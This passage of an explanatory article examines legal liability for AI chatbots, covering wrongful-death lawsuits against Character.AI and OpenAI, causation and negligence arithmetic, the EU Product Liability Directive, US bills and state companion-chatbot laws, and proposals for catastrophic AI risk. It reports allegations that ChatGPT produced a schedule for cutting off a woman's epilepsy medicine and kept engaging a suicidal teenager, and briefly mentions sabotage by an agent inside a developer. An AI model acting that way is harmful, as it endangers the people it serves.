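Conway also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage". The companies had compared it to video games and social media, which have such protection, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. Another court could accept a better explanation. Free-speech protection would not cover every answer, since the law already punishes some speech, such as fraud, but it would make many claims much harder to win. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't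 Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida shooting has told the court there that free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

### Proving what caused a death

A plaintiff has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the defect, and that the connection is close enough to make the company responsible. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the connection, but they make exceptions, such as when a hospital had custody of a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had custody of Sewell, and Conway relied instead on the foreseeable risk the company had created.

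Showing that the death would not otherwise have happened is harder. With drugs, some American courts accept statistics. If a product multiplies the risk of an illness by R, then among users who fall ill:

share of cases caused by the product = (R − 1) / R

The share exceeds one half, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, only when R is above 2. In the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal, R was 1.92, so the share was 0.92 / 1.92, or about 48 per cent. A typical patient relying on that figure alone would narrowly lose, even though the drug caused nearly half of the cases. Merck won many of the court trials, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims.

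Nobody has calculated R for suicide among chatbot users. But families often have a written record of what the product did before the death, which no Vioxx patient had. The record is most useful when the person followed a specific instruction. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the chat log contains that schedule and the medical records show that she followed it, a jury would have to infer much less than in a suicide case.

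### Whether a safer design was available

Many American states require a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective to identify a reasonable alternative design. California also allows a plaintiff to argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines make this argument.

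Adam Raine's family can also point to an alternative design. They say OpenAI already had technology to stop a conversation and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that it was impossible to detect the danger.

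It could still argue that stopping the conversation would do more harm than good. A traditional test of negligence is whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevented:

a company is careless if B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that ending conversations about suicide would cost $50 million a year, including the harm to people cut off while getting useful support. If this precaution prevented 20 deaths a year, and the court valued each at $10 million, the benefit would be $200 million and the company would be careless to leave it out. If it prevented two, the benefit would be $20 million and the company could reasonably leave it out. OpenAI has published no figures showing which of these invented cases is closer to the truth, though a court can order the company to hand over its internal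 research.

### Dividing blame between developer and integrator

Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. As Conway described Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially helped to integrate the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

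Conway said using technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and supplied specialised computing without which the app couldn't have existed. Conway let the claim go ahead on that basis, along with a claim that Google had knowingly assisted in wrongdoing.

By this reasoning, a developer that sells ordinary access to a sound model would rarely be liable for what an integrator builds with it, but a developer that helps design the product might be. The main responsibility would fall on the business that chooses the audience, instructions and tools, which is sensible for most harms. This works less well when the integrator is too small to pay a judgment, or when the fault is a tendency of the model that only the developer could have found and corrected.

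### The European directive

The European Union has legislated on several points that American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. A substantially modified product can count as new, so a major update could bring an existing model under the directive.

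The directive imposes strict liability for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim. Four of its rules matter most for AI:

- A manufacturer normally escapes liability for defects that appeared after sale, but not if they came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
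- If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.
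- The makers of the product and of a defective component can both be liable for the whole loss. An integrator that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

For the Raines, the rules on evidence would probably matter most, because OpenAI holds most of the information about how its model worked. In most countries, companies can still avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. AI developers may rely heavily on this defence, because their models often behave in ways they did not expect.

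A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Europeans hurt by the same model could therefore have different rights for a time. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made other kinds of claims over AI easier to bring.

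### American bills and state laws

The United States has no equivalent statute. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and so settle whether product law applies to them. California and New York have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners.

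| Measure | Main rules | Who can sue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Makes developers liable for faulty design, failure to warn and broken promises about safety; makes integrators liable if they substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | The federal government, states and injured people | A bill; lapses in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it |
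| California's SB 243 | Requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI where users might be misled, and operators to have a procedure for suicidal users; adds protections for known minors | Injured people, for at least $1,000 a violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | The state's attorney general | In force since November 2025 |

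The state laws make some lawsuits simpler because a plaintiff can show that a required procedure was missing instead of arguing about what a careful company would have done. Another California law, also in force since January 2026, stops developers and users of AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

In autumn 2026, senators of both parties went further and proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when somebody misuses the models or agents carry out cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposal would address harms that ordinary product law handles badly.

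### Strangers and diffuse harm

Liability works reasonably well in a case like the Raines', where the injured person is known, used the product, and left records that a court can examine. It works less well when a user hurts somebody else. Courts often hold the criminal alone responsible unless the company could have foreseen the crime. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

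The distinction between users and strangers can apply within a single family. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and separate lawsuits blame ChatGPT for each death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge let the federal case over Soelberg's suicide continue alongside the state case over the killing. Adams's side may be easier to sympathise with, but it has to connect the chatbot to another person's violent act.

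Courts can sometimes act before a product's user hurts someone else. Also in April, a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order in effect withdrew the product from one customer. It was possible because she knew who was threatening her and which product he used, while most victims of voice-cloning scams know neither. The directive will give European claimants some help, since a third party's act doesn't reduce a company's liability for a defect that also contributed to the harm, but they will still have to show that the product was defective.

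Diffuse harm fits the consumer-product model even less well. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $20 each, the total is $20 million, but no one person has a reason to sue. Class actions, in which one case covers many people, can deal with some of this. State governments can also sue without finding an injured individual. In October 2026 eight attorneys general did so, accusing OpenAI mainly of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar case in June. But a company can reduce its exposure to such suits by promising less, without making its product any safer. Lawsuits are also not well suited to harms with no particular victim or culprit, such as a general loss of trust in photographs.

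### Losses larger than a company

A company can't pay out more than it has, so its expected bill for a disaster is at most:

expected payment = chance of disaster × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a developer has assets of $500 billion and creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the expected payment is only $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer one-twentieth of the incentive it should have, or none if the disaster would kill everyone who could sue.

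One reply is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer charges for a risk before anything happens and has its own reasons to inspect the company and demand precautions. American nuclear plants, for example, must each carry $500 million of cover, and together they back a shared fund of about $16 billion. But that fund would cover less than 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price, and some are already pulling back from AI risks. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

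The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for advanced AI on the ground that building it is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Victims would no longer have to prove that a developer was careless. The limit on what the developer could pay would remain, so Weil also proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the plaintiff's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one:

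extra payment per case = expected yearly harm too large to compensate ÷ expected number of smaller cases a year

In the example, nearly all of the $10 billion in expected yearly harm is beyond the developer's means. If the same danger also caused 20 smaller accidents a year that led to successful lawsuits, the developer would pay about $500 million extra in each case. It would then pay for the risk of disaster while it was still solvent and the potential victims of a disaster were still alive.

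The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the experts who assess frontier models disagree about that chance. American law also limits punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for serious misconduct, the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the plaintiff's loss, and a jury may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's plan would therefore probably need new legislation. A near miss that injured nobody would not lead to a lawsuit.

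Product liability does not cover a model that its developer has not released. Under the European directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market. Product liability would therefore usually not apply to the theft of an unreleased model or to sabotage by an agent inside the company, however much damage followed.

Other kinds of liability can apply to a company's internal conduct. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of the July 2026 break-in without being its customer, because ordinary negligence doesn't depend on a sale. Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Weil's proposal would also cover training, because it attaches liability to the dangerous activity rather than the finished product. All three still require a harmed outsider or a state with enough evidence to sue,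 and both may depend on the company disclosing what happened.
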